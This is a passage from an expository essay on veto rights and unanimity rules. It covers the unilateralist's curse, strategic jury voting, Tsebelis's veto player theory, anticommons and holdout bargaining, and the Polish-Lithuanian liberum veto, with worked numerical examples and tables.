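Much of this disagreement is about β. When a failed attempt does little harm and a success is worth a great deal, β is small and the Sah and Stiglitz rule favours letting anyone try. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a molecule that might treat malaria but might also have side effects. The researcher should pass it on even if others would not, because many later stages of drug development exist to detect side effects. Markets rely on entrepreneurs similarly. Most people may think an entrepreneur's idea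 is worthless, and they are usually right, but the economy gains from the attempts.

In both examples the lone actor starts something that others can still stop. Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most where no such protection exists, including with rare but extreme risks, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. He cites research that makes flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The scientists who defended it relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, procedures that had developed around ordinary research. His example of weak regulation is leaded petrol, because governments in the 1920s had little ability to detect its harm.

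### When unanimity lets a bad act through

Requiring everyone's consent can keep one person's mistake from starting a disaster. If five members each approve a bad project 20% of the time, unanimity lets through 0.03% of bad projects. That figure assumes members vote according to their own impressions whatever the rule, but a rule can change how people vote. Sah and Stiglitz allowed for something like this in 1986, when they compared a two-member hierarchy with a two-member polyarchy and considered how the structure affects each member's errors.

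Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worked out the consequences for juries in 1998. Under unanimity, a juror whose private impression is that the defendant is innocent can change the verdict only if everyone else votes to convict. If the others are voting honestly, they all have the impression that the defendant is guilty, and their combined evidence outweighs the juror's own. The juror therefore votes to convict. Other jurors can reason in the same way, so their votes to convict become weaker evidence of guilt. As with the fifteen agents, the outcome is stable when jurors whose impression is innocence vote to convict part of the time.

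The same reasoning applies to any project that needs everyone's approval. Here are the results for five members who are right 80% of the time, when good and bad projects are equally common and matter equally:

| Rule and manner of voting | A bad project passes | A good project passes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, honest voting | 0.03% | 33% |
| Unanimity, strategic voting | 11% | 63% |
| Majority, honest voting | 6% | 94% |

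Under unanimity, strategic members who think the project is bad approve it 56% of the time. This lets many good projects pass that would otherwise be blocked, but it also makes unanimity worse than majority rule at stopping bad ones. Under majority rule, members have no reason to vote against their impressions, since a member casting the deciding vote knows only that the other four have split evenly.

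Adding members doesn't solve the problem. With twelve members and the same assumptions, a bad project passes 14% of the time, and the figure approaches 16% as the group grows. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved that as juries grow, the chance of a mistake approaches zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. If members consider approving something bad nine times worse than losing something good, the 16% limit falls to about 0.8%. This matters for catastrophic risks, where even strategic members would presumably demand strong evidence.

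*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in the laboratory, varying group size (three or six), the rule (majority or unanimity) and whether members could deliberate before voting. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts for individuals.

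However, the working-paper version of McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), *An Experimental Study of Jury Decisions*, reports that juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the reverse of the prediction. The economists could explain both findings with a model in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction, so occasional mistakes could easily outweigh the effect of strategic voting.

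Later experiments support the same conclusion. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt, and found that people do vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules led to different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. When participants could talk before voting, they mostly revealed what they knew, the differences between the rules shrank, and the groups made better decisions.

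Discussion also matters in theory. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model to allow communication and mistrials, and identifies general conditions under which jurors can do no better than vote honestly. When they do, unanimity produces fewer trial errors than any other rule. Mistrials help because a split jury no longer means acquittal. A single vote can then decide between a mistrial and either conviction or acquittal, so a juror can't assume that their vote matters only when everyone else favours conviction. International bodies resemble this extended model to the extent that a blocked proposal can come back in another form, but the original model is closer if the chance to act won't recur.

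Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe (2018) argue for a rule that separates a veto from an ordinary "no". Members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. They consider a group that wants to change the status quo only if no member loses by it. Under unanimity, a "no" from someone with slight doubts has the same effect as a "no" from someone who knows the change would ruin them. With a separate veto, the doubter can vote no honestly and leave the majority to weigh the evidence, while the member who would be ruined can still stop the change. This rule depends on members saving the veto for real harm, and members who sell their consent have no reason to do that.

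### Mistakes that members share

Members who trained at the same schools or trust the same expert will sometimes make the same mistake. Even a modest overlap in their mistakes removes most of the protection that several vetoes provide.

Take the five honest vetoers again, and suppose that 10% of the time they all adopt one shared verdict, which is wrong with the usual probability of 20%. The chance that a bad project passes is then

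0.9 × 0.2⁵ + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0203

compared with 0.0003 when they always judge independently. The risk has become more than sixty times as large. Adding vetoers hardly helps, because the shared verdict alone lets through 2% of bad projects however many people sign off on it. Two officers who must both approve a missile launch give little more protection than one if both are looking at the same faulty warning.

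Shared verdicts have a smaller effect when anyone may act alone. The chance that somebody starts a bad project falls from 67% to 63%, because a group of people who think alike is less likely to include someone who makes an unusual mistake. The chance that somebody starts a good project falls from almost 100% to 98%.

Unanimous approval also becomes weaker evidence. When the five judge independently, a good project is 1,024 times as likely as a bad one to win all five votes. With the occasional shared verdict, it is only about 18 times as likely. A four-to-one vote can then be stronger evidence than a unanimous one. A good project is still 64 times as likely as a bad one to receive it, because a split shows that the members did not share a verdict.

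As a result, unanimity is no longer the best rule for these five members at any value of β. Requiring a fifth approval improves on requiring four only if β is at least 64. But once β exceeds about 18, even projects that win all five votes lose more than they gain on average, so the group would do better to reject everything than to rely on unanimity.

A reader's comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru. Any action the guru favours appears to have overwhelming support, though only one person has thought about it. The comment recommends that people form their own views but combine many views before taking important actions. Governments that all asked the same AI system a question would be like the guru's followers to the extent that they relied on its answer. Each could still refuse consent, but a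 mistake in the answer could lead them all to consent.

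## How vetoes keep the status quo in place

Parties in a legislature usually want different results, unlike the members in the jury and committee models. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis proposed a theory of how far policy can change under these conditions. He expanded it in *Veto Players* (2002).

A veto player is a person or body with a veto right over policy changes. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the president, the House and the Senate in the United States. Coalition politics creates others, because each party in a coalition government can usually stop a bill. By this count, the United States and Italy had many veto players when Tsebelis wrote, while Britain and Greece had one each.

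Who holds a veto depends on how parties form coalitions as well as on the voting rule. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) imagines a parliament in which five parties each hold a fifth of the seats. If any three can combine to pass a law, no party has a veto. If three of them form a government and always vote together, each of those three has a veto, and policy becomes harder to change even though the rule is still a simple majority.

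### The winset and the core

The winset is the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo. The unanimity core is the set of policies that the players would not unanimously agree to change, because any change would make at least one of them worse off. If the status quo is in the core, the winset is empty.

Suppose three players are setting a budget, and their ideal amounts are 2, 5 and 8. Each prefers whatever is closer to their ideal. If the status quo is s, a player with ideal x will accept any replacement between s and 2x − s, the point equally far from x on the other side.

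| Who must agree | Acceptable instead of 6 | Acceptable instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Player at 2 | −2 to 6 | −6 to 10 |
| Player at 5 | 4 to 6 | 0 to 10 |
| Player at 8 | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| All three | nothing | 6 to 10 |
| Any two | 4 to 6 | 0 to 10 |

A status quo budget of 6 cannot change under unanimity, because the player at 8 wants more and the players at 2 and 5 want less. Under majority rule, the players at 2 and 5 can agree on any amount between 4 and 6. If the player at 5 makes the proposal, the budget moves to 5 and stays there, since no majority prefers any other amount. The unanimity core, by contrast, contains every amount from 2 to 8.

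A status quo of 10 can move under either rule, because all three players prefer a lower value. The outcome depends on who proposes. Under unanimity, the player at 8 can propose 8 and get it, while the other two can get no lower than just above 6. Under majority rule, the player at 2 can get 2, because the player at 5 prefers it to 10.

The power to propose matters most when the winset is large and has no value when it is empty. Tsebelis found an early statement about the limits of a pure veto in Livy's history of Rome. The tribunes, who represented the common people, could block measures but had no executive authority, and Livy wrote that the people would never have an equal share in government until they gained it.

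A good proposal can pass when it suits every veto player, as the smallpox campaign suited rich countries. But if the status quo is in the core, even an excellent proposal will fail, because at least one veto player will prefer the status quo. Tsebelis left payments between players out of the model because he thought allowing them would make almost any outcome possible.

### Number, distance and cohesion

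Adding a veto player either shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged. If a fourth player with an ideal of 7 joins the three above, the winset stays the same, because this player accepts every replacement for 10 that the others accept. If the fourth player's ideal is 11 instead, the core stretches from 2 to 11, and the players can no longer change a budget of 10.

Tsebelis calls the first case absorption. It holds for any number of issues, and his proof is short:

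1. Suppose all the existing players prefer some policy X to the status quo, but the newcomer does not.
2. Draw the line of points equally far from X and the status quo. With more than two issues, this is a plane or its equivalent.
3. All the existing players are on X's side of the line, and the newcomer is on the other side.
4. A newcomer whose ideal lies among those of the others cannot be on the opposite side from all of them. Such a newcomer must therefore prefer X too.

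Counting veto players can therefore be misleading, because the size of the core depends on how far apart the most extreme players are. Players at 2 and 8 produce the same core as players at 2, 5 and 8, while fifty players between 4 and 6 produce a much smaller one.

Cohesion, meaning how closely the members of a collective veto player agree with one another, can make policy more or less stable. Tsebelis first argued that cohesive bodies make it more stable. When a chamber decides several issues by simple majority, scattered members can form many different majorities, which leaves room for small changes. He later found that cohesion makes policy less stable if the chamber needs more than a simple majority. Suppose four of five members must agree on a single issue. If their ideals are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, they cannot change a policy anywhere from 4 to 6. If their ideals are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, that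 range widens to 3 through 7.

Some bodies also need more agreement than their rules seem to require. Tsebelis notes that the European Parliament can pass certain amendments only with a majority of all its members, so being absent has the same effect as voting no. If a quarter of the members stay away, two thirds of those present must approve, and if half stay away, everyone present must. Ending a filibuster, a debate prolonged to prevent a vote, takes three fifths of the members of the United States Senate, so 41 of the 100 senators can block most important bills.

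### Do more vetoes mean less change?

Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) tested the theory on laws about working time and working conditions. He used a data set of significant laws compiled by Herbert Döring and his collaborators, and measured the distance between governing parties mainly from experts' left–right ratings. Governments whose parties were furthest apart passed about one significant labour law fewer than single-party governments. Countries with many veto players passed more laws overall, but fewer significant ones.

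In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Steffen Ganghof (2003) pointed out that this result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Without them, the relationship is no longer statistically significant. Three of the four lasted unusually long and so had more time to pass laws.

Evidence from the United States also fits the theory poorly. David Mayhew found in 1991 that the country passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster gives the minority party a veto in either case. This explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how an analyst can protect the theory from contrary results by revising the list of veto players.

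Ganghof considers this a general weakness. Researchers who are flexible enough about who the veto players are and what they want can nearly always find an explanation that fits. One study of pension reform found that the British government, supposedly a single veto player, had made concessions. The study explained these concessions by dividing the government into several players.

The players' preferences are also hard to know, because they depend on beliefs about what policies will do. After the United States cut taxes in 1986, Labor governments in Australia and New Zealand made cuts comparable to Margaret Thatcher's, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Ganghof argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about the effects of tax rates. The Australian Senate could have blocked Australia's cuts but did not. If a shock changes everyone's beliefs in the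 same direction, the number of vetoes may hardly matter.

Courts and opposition parties are difficult to classify. Tsebelis expects constitutional judges to be absorbed, meaning that they add no constraint beyond those of the other veto players, because the parties that appoint them choose people with similar views. In Germany, however, judges and parties both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally, but parties weigh it against budgets and elections. The Constitutional Court has therefore been an important veto player on tax.

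An opposition party may also block a bill it likes so that the government gets no credit for passing it. Ganghof represents this with a sacrifice ratio. This is the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept, divided by the distance between that ideal and the status quo. In Tsebelis's model the ratio is 1, so the player at 8 will replace a budget of 10 with anything between 6 and 10. If the player's ratio is 0.6, it will accept only a budget between 6.8 and 9.2.

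Because nobody has a good measure of these preferences, Ganghof concludes that the labour-law test could neither confirm nor refute the theory, which he still values as a framework. Later work supports his doubts about treating all vetoes alike. *No Irish Need Apply?* (2010) compared the theory with significant laws passed in Ireland between 1949 and 2000 and found that some of its basic assumptions do not fit Irish parties and institutions. In *Equilibrium Veto Players* (2016), Ganghof and Eppner argue, based on 21 democracies between 1955 and 2015, that institutions with equal formal vetoes constrain governments to different degrees.

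### Stable and adaptable at once

*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* (Tommasi, Scartascini and Stein, 2010), a working paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, found that countries with more veto players were not less adaptable, and on several measures were more so. The paper calls a policy adaptable if it responds adequately to economic shocks, and stable if it does not change for other reasons. If vetoes only made change harder, countries with more stable policies should be less adaptable. Across 117 countries, the correlation between stability and adaptability was 0.11 after controlling for income, region and legal origin, which is not statistically significant. With measures based on government spending in 92 countries, the correlation was about 0.3.

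The study's main measures come largely from surveys of experts and business people, who may rate a government they admire highly on everything. Rich, well-run countries may also have both more vetoes and better civil services, and the controls may not account for this. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a simple trade-off than for the view that vetoes help countries adapt.

Tommasi and colleagues also explain how vetoes could help. Suppose two of three parties must agree each year, and chance decides which two. A party in power today has a one-in-three chance of being excluded next year, so it may write its policy into the constitution, where nobody can adjust it when conditions change. If all three always have a veto, none fears exclusion, and they can leave the policy flexible. In a second model, where the parties deal with one another indefinitely, more vetoes make it less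 profitable to break a cooperative arrangement, because whoever breaks it must share the gains with more partners.

Both models assume shocks that call for a response that benefits everyone. The budget example shows how much this assumption matters. If a crisis raises all three ideals by 5, to 7, 10 and 13, everyone wants to spend more than 6, but under unanimity the budget can rise only to 8 because the player at 7 refuses anything higher. If the crisis raises the ideals by only 3, to 5, 8 and 11, a budget of 6 is still in the core and cannot move.

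### When the default is unsafe

As the asteroid example showed, blocking is safe only if the default is acceptable. Tsebelis recognized that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", since without a new decision a temporary law may expire or a government may lose its authority to spend. In a sample of 541 bills from eighteen Western European countries between 1981 and 1991, the final vote was between the bill and the status quo for 73%. For the others, the rules or a separate vote determined the alternative to the bill.

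The default can also get worse while the law stays the same. Jacob Hacker called this policy drift in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), his study of American social policy. A minimum wage fixed in dollars buys less each year if prices rise, and a pension system designed for lifelong employees protects fewer people if jobs become less secure. The sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen, whom Tommasi and colleagues quote, similarly wrote that welfare states reflect "a society that no longer obtains".

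Suppose the effects of a law slide from 8 to 3 as conditions change. Under majority rule, the players at 5 and 8 can bring the effects back to 5. Under unanimity, the player at 2 will refuse to correct the slide because it benefits them throughout. All three players will want a correction only if the effects fall below 2. A wider core therefore allows drift to do more damage before everyone agrees to act.

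Hacker argued that some drift is deliberate. Opponents of a popular programme may lack the votes to repeal it, but they can veto the updates that would keep it effective. The programme then weakens without being repealed, and voters may find it hard to see who is responsible.

In American health insurance, blocked action let a problem grow. President Clinton proposed a plan for universal coverage in 1993, but congressional committees rewrote it in so many contradictory ways that its supporters gave it up. In Tsebelis's account, the status quo lay among the positions of the president, the House and the Senate, so only small changes were possible. According to Census Bureau estimates, about 13% of Americans had no health insurance in 1987, 15% in 1993 and 16%, or about 50 million people, in 2010, when Congress passed a broad reform. Clinton's plan might have had serious faults of its own, but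 rejecting it did not keep the uninsured share at its 1993 level.

Delay can also close off options, a harm these figures don't measure. In Poland-Lithuania, an extreme case, a single deputy could end a session of parliament, and such vetoes left the country exposed by blocking action.

### The defence of stability

Stability has value because people make plans that depend on the law. A government that wants factories may promise low taxes and then raise them once the factories exist. Investors who expect this will not build. The promise is easier to believe if several veto players would have to agree to the increase. Witold Henisz found higher growth in countries with more such constraints. Tsebelis warns, however, that vetoes preserve bad policies as well as good ones. He expects a country with many veto players to keep large deficits large, as Italy did, and small deficits small, as Switzerland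 did.

Vetoes can also protect minorities from a majority that would take their property or their rights. James Madison argued that the more two chambers differed, the less likely they were to combine for a bad purpose. But a veto protects any group that benefits from the status quo, including a privileged one. Tsebelis cites pre-revolutionary France and white-ruled South Africa as cases where a small minority controlled the government and the ability to make changes was desirable.

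In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock offered a way to weigh these considerations. A person choosing a voting rule expects some harm from being outvoted, which falls as the threshold k rises and reaches zero at unanimity. Reaching agreement also takes time and effort, which rise with k, and steeply near unanimity because each remaining member can bargain harder. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the expected harm and the time and effort, and there is no general reason for it to be a simple majority.

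Here is an invented example for nine members, in which the expected harm is (9 − k)² and the cost of agreement is 36/(10 − k):

| Threshold k | Harm from being outvoted | Cost of agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 7 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

The best threshold is seven. If being outvoted did four times as much harm, the best threshold would be eight. For the same reason, Buchanan and Tullock favoured stricter rules for decisions, such as those affecting property and basic rights, that could seriously harm the people who lose the vote.

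The calculation leaves out the harm a member suffers when others block something the member needs. That harm rises with the threshold and is greatest under unanimity, where the harm from being outvoted is zero. If being blocked is as harmful as being outvoted, the harm from being blocked equals (k − 1)² in the example, and the best threshold falls from seven to five, a simple majority. A high threshold is therefore easier to justify when people can live with the default than when the default is getting worse.

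## Vetoes used to hold out for payment

Tsebelis left payments out of his model, but in practice people often sell their consent. Payment can rescue a good project that would leave one member worse off, because the others can compensate that member out of their gains. The prospect of payment also gives members who would benefit anyway a reason to refuse until someone pays them. An actor who does this is a holdout, and is not a correct actor even if they judge the project accurately. If several members hold out at once, a project can fail even though all of them think it is good.

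Buying adjoining plots of land is the simplest case. *Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) describes two neighbours who each value their own plot at $100,000, and a developer who would pay up to $250,000 for both but nothing for one alone. A sale would create a $50,000 gain for the three to share. If each neighbour demands $130,000, the developer won't buy and the gain is lost.

They would have a good chance of agreeing if everyone knew what the plots were worth to the others. Suppose instead that each owner's value could be anything from a to b with equal likelihood, and that the developer, who values the pair at V, makes a single final offer of β to each. The developer's expected profit is

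(V − 2β) × ((β − a)/(b − a))²

The first factor is the profit if both owners accept, and the second is the chance that they do. The best offer is β = (V + a)/3. If V is $250,000 and the owners' values range from $80,000 to $120,000, the developer should offer each owner $110,000, and both will accept 56% of the time. The sale would always be worth making, since the plots are worth at most $240,000 to their owners. It still fails 44% of the time because the developer risks a refusal in order to pay less, even though neither owner is holding out for more.

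### Moscow's empty shops

In the early 1990s many shops in Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. The legal scholar Michael Heller (1998) explained this as an anticommons, a resource that is underused because each of its many owners can bar others from using it. It is the opposite of a commons, such as a fishery, which many people may use and nobody may close to others. Soviet law had divided control of buildings among many agencies, which kept much of their power after the Soviet Union collapsed. Heller counted thirteen official or semi-official bodies with a say in how commercial property was used. A trader needed permission from several of them to open a shop, but could avoid most of this by selling from a kiosk.

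Brian Sawers argues in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia* that poverty and weak institutions explain the kiosks better than fragmented ownership does. Small businesses could hardly borrow, and a kiosk cost much less than a shop. Kiosks could also escape some of the taxes, bribes and extortion that fell on larger firms. Informal traders dominate retail in most poor countries, including many where ownership of city property is not fragmented. Nobody had measured how many Moscow shops were empty.

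Part of this disagreement is about labels, since an official can charge a bribe for a permit only because he can refuse to issue it. But the shortage of credit would have kept many shops empty even if one office had issued all the permits. The Moscow case is therefore more useful as an illustration of how an anticommons works than as proof that one caused the empty shops.

### What many owners charge

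James Buchanan, who co-wrote *The Calculus of Consent*, later worked out the mathematics of the anticommons with Yong Yoon. Their paper *Symmetric Tragedies* (2000) uses the example of a vacant lot beside a village. When Q cars park there, each driver is willing to pay P = a − bQ, which falls as Q rises because crowding makes the lot less convenient. Each of n owners sells a permit of a different colour, and a driver needs all n colours to park.

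1. Owner i chooses the price pᵢ that maximizes pᵢ × (a − p₁ − … − pₙ)/b, taking the other prices as given. The best choice satisfies pᵢ = a − (p₁ + … + pₙ).
2. All owners face the same condition, so they all charge the same price p. Then p = a − np, which gives p = a/(n + 1).
3. A driver pays na/(n + 1) in total, so the number of cars falls to Q = a/(b(n + 1)).
4. The owners' total revenue is na²/(b(n + 1)²).

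If a is $10 and b is 10 cents, the results are:

| Owners | Each charges | A driver pays | Cars | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 50 | $250 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 33 | $222 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $7.50 | 25 | $188 |
| 9 | $1.00 | $9.00 | 10 | $90 |
| 20 | $0.48 | $9.52 | 5 | $45 |

With nine owners, a fifth as many cars park as with a single owner, and total revenue is 36% as high. Each of the nine charges only a fifth of the single owner's price, so none of them looks greedy. But when a higher price drives a customer away, the owner who raised it loses $1 and the nine together lose $9, so all nine would earn more if they all charged less.

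The model also covers the opposite case, in which nine people each have the right to fill the lot with cars and none can exclude the others. Together they park 90 cars, and crowding reduces the value of a space to $1, so the lot is again worth $90. Overuse under initiative rights therefore wastes as much as underuse under veto rights, though the two losses are exactly equal only when demand is linear.

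Buchanan and Yoon treat the single owner's 50 cars as the ideal because they assume that all drivers are alike and that only crowding lowers the value of a space. If demand falls instead because some drivers care less about convenience, the ideal is to let all 100 cars park, for a total value of $500. A single owner's lot would then produce $375 of that value, and a lot with nine owners only $95.

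The result depends on the owners setting their prices separately. In principle they could sign a contract to charge less and share the revenue, but Buchanan and Yoon assume that something prevents this. Not every veto holder wants revenue. Buchanan heard in Sardinia of a proposed resort that needed permits from a tourist board, a hotel agency and a wildlife agency. A wildlife official may sincerely want to prevent the resort, and payment won't change a zealot's mind. Buchanan and Yoon also acknowledge that environmental agencies have stopped harmful developments as well as valuable ones.

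### The search for gridlock in patents

Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the argument to biomedical research in 1998. Since the 1980s American universities had been able to patent more of their basic findings, so a company developing a drug might need licences from many patent holders, any of whom could refuse or charge too much. The predicted gridlock has often been hard to find. In a later book, excerpted in Porchlight Books' *Gridlock Economy*, Heller replies that underuse is hard to see because innovators do not advertise the projects they abandon.

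This is a fair warning that a lack of visible gridlock doesn't prove all is well. But we would also see no gridlock if patents blocked no research, so its absence can't count as evidence for the theory. Sawers makes a related complaint that people call something an anticommons only after judging it underused, when whether it is underused is often the point in dispute. The model also leaves out the possibilities that companies are getting their licences or finding ways around particular patents.

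### Holding out in the laboratory

Field evidence on land is also thin, because outsiders can rarely observe what a plot is worth to its buyer and seller, as Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues point out in *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets those values. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) tested six versions of a game in which one person needed agreements from several others. Holding out was common in all of them, and on average it paid. Yet when players had several rounds to negotiate, nearly all deals eventually went through. Players also made less aggressive opening demands when delay cost them money.

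Winn and McCarter's review of such experiments found that between 0% and 41.4% of multi-round negotiations failed, and the average was 8.7%. Most of these experiments may exaggerate holding out, because a seller could earn money only by getting a high price. In Winn and McCarter's own experiment, sellers could profit by keeping their plots, and some sales were not worth making. Delays and failures cost the participants 18.1% of the available gain. Sellers refused a profitable offer in 22.6% of cases, but 60% of buyers' final offers were too low to maximize their own profit, so the buyers' caution accounted for much of the delay.

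These groups were small. A negotiation with two or three landowners usually succeeds after some haggling, but that is weak evidence about a treaty that needs 44 ratifications.

### Bargaining under unanimity and majority

The voting rule affects how much a member gains by refusing. *Legislative bargaining with private information* (Piazolo and Vanberg, 2024) describes a proposer who needs the consent of two other people under unanimity, or of either one under majority rule. Suppose the proposer has $100 to share, and each of the others would have either $10 or $30 without a deal, but only they know which. If the first offer fails, the proposer may get one more chance.

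Under unanimity, a "no" suggests that the person has $30 to lose and needs a better offer, so someone with only $10 to lose also has a reason to vote no. Under majority rule, a person who votes no risks being excluded, because the proposer can buy the other vote instead. Votes therefore cost more under unanimity, and the first offer is more likely to fail. However, the person excluded under majority rule may get nothing, which is less than they would have had without a deal.

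Members can also hold out in public. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model negotiations in which, before anyone makes a proposal, each member can vow to reject any share below a chosen minimum. Some vows later fail, for example because new evidence gives a government an excuse to back down. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that the Turkish president's announcement before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO was such a tactic.

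Under unanimity, a proposer must satisfy every vow that holds, and the vows can add up to more than there is to share. In the model, costly delay is always a possible outcome and often the only one, and it gets worse as the group grows. If the rule requires agreement from all members but one, the delay disappears, because the proposer can leave out whoever demands the most and members therefore compete to demand less.

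With this remedy, a guarantee against bad projects requires only one more correct actor. But the prediction comes from a model in which members know one another's positions and the project can work without one of them. The eradication of smallpox did not meet the second condition, because it needed every country to take part.

Majority rule can also produce agreement too early. Miettinen and Vanberg cite work by Hülya Eraslan and Antonio Merlo on groups whose total gain varies over time. A proposer may prefer to win a bare majority's support for a poor deal now, whereas a group that needs unanimity waits when waiting is worthwhile. A later experiment by Agranov and colleagues supports this result.

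### When unanimity wins better terms

A veto can help the group as a whole when the proposal comes from outside. Bond and Eraslan (2007), in *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals*, consider a company that owes money to many creditors. The creditors can close it and collect $100, or accept a share of its future earnings, which are equally likely to be $100 or $200. The owner, who wants to keep the company running, makes one offer. Each creditor has some private evidence about the earnings.

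Under majority rule, a large group of creditors votes accurately. An offer of half the earnings passes only when the earnings will be $200. The creditors get $100 whether it passes or fails, which is no more than they would get from closure. The owner will make this low offer if rejection would not hurt the owner much. Under unanimity, the owner has to satisfy even the most pessimistic creditor. If that creditor thinks the chance of high earnings is one in three, they expect the company to earn $133 on average, and the owner must offer three quarters of the earnings. Everyone then accepts, and the creditors receive $112.50 on average.

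The creditors do better under unanimity, even though it makes them accept an offer worth only $75 when earnings are low. If failure would hurt the owner badly enough, the creditors do better under majority voting, because the owner then offers them all the earnings and they receive $150 on average.

Nobody in this example can hold out for a private payment, because the offer treats all creditors alike. A rule requiring equal terms could therefore remove one reason to abuse vetoes while keeping the vetoes themselves. But it would also prevent a proposer from paying more to members the project would harm more, so some worthwhile deals would fail.

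### Remedies and their costs

Competition between sellers works well when the buyer has alternatives. When Winn and McCarter let the buyer choose a less valuable substitute plot, the loss fell from 18.1% to 11.5% of the available gain, and sellers refused profitable offers in only 6.7% of cases. In an earlier experiment by Cadigan and others, the buyer needed two of three plots, and all 64 groups reached a deal. Competition cannot help when the project needs every one of the holders to agree.

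An assurance contract commits each signatory only if enough others sign. In the parking example, suppose eight of the nine owners merge and the ninth stays out. With only two sellers, total revenue rises from $90 to $222 and the ninth owner takes half, so every owner would like to be the one who stays out. If the merger instead takes effect only when all nine sign, an owner who refuses gets $10, compared with about $28 for joining on equal terms.

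The contract still gives the ninth owner a veto, which they can use to demand a larger share. Economists have also proved that voluntary agreement tends to fail in large groups whose members have private information. The organizer can require fewer than nine signatures, but then people outside the contract may profit from it.

Company shareholders often agree in advance to a drag-along clause. If a specified majority accepts an offer for the company, it can force the rest to sell on the same terms. This prevents a small shareholder from blocking the sale to get a better price for their own shares. It also prevents a small shareholder from blocking the sale when they correctly think the company is worth more than the offer.

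A group can also require unanimity until a deadline and a majority afterwards. A veto can then delay a decision only until the deadline, so it is worth less to a holdout. But members who expect to be in the majority have little reason to compromise before the deadline, and a member who would suffer serious harm can hold out until then and still lose.

Compulsory purchase, called eminent domain in the United States, lets the state or a buyer it authorizes take property for a price set by law. In Winn and McCarter's experiment, it reduced refusals of profitable offers to 4.3% of cases, but the participants still lost 18.6% of the available gain, slightly more than they lost without it. Both sides spent money trying to influence the price, and some owners had to sell plots they valued more than the buyer did. In 2013 the city of Modesto, California, spent $180,000 on legal fees to buy a strip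 of land for $120,000.

A court can order a sale without knowing whether the owner is holding out for a higher price or has good reason to think the project is a mistake. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the United States Supreme Court allowed New London, Connecticut, to transfer private homes to a developer, and seven families had to leave. The developer never raised the money and gave up in 2008. In 2014 the land was still an empty field.

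## Unanimity in Poland-Lithuania and under the Articles of Confederation

Poland-Lithuania and the union that thirteen American states joined in 1781 both required unanimous consent for decisions they came to depend on. No court could overrule a deputy in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament or one of the American states, whereas the homeowners in New London had to leave because a court could overrule them. Both unions eventually found ways around the requirement.

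### One deputy in two hundred

The parliament of Poland-Lithuania, the Sejm, consisted of the king, a Senate of about 150 bishops and high officials, and a chamber of deputies with about 200 members by the eighteenth century. Local assemblies of nobles elected the deputies and gave them instructions. Under the liberum veto, Latin for "free veto", any deputy could end the session by calling "I do not allow it". His objection also cancelled everything the session had passed, because the nobles treated the laws of one Sejm as a single whole.

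Earlier Sejms had often dealt with objections one law at a time. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, cites a diary of the 1611 session, whose members crossed out and tore up each proposed law that somebody opposed, and still had 140 left at two in the morning. In 1638 the Sejm dropped some laws because two deputies objected, though a diarist considered those laws "very necessary". Unanimity was already the ideal, but other sessions passed laws that not everyone supported, and only 11 of the 69 Sejms that Czapliński counts between 1572 and 1652 passed no laws.

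The first liberum veto is usually dated to 9 March 1652, when the deputy Władysław Siciński protested against extending the session and left. His colleagues did not notice immediately, according to Choińska-Mika's *Liberum veto i polski parlamentaryzm*. In *Zasada jednomyślności w rozwoju polskiego parlamentaryzmu do roku 1652*, Dąbrowski (2003) points out that Siciński refused only the extension, and that it was not unusual for a Sejm to break up in this way. But his protest set a precedent. In 1669 another deputy ended a session before its time was up, and laws of 1669 and 1673 turned the custom into a legal right. In 1688 the Sejm broke up before electing a speaker.

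Sessions failed much more often after 1652 than before:

| Period | Sessions that passed no laws |
|---|---|
| 1572–1652 | 11 of 69 |
| 1674–1696 (John III Sobieski) | about half, broken by vetoes |
| 1697–1733 (Augustus II) | 10 of 18 |
| 1734–1763 (Augustus III) | all but one |

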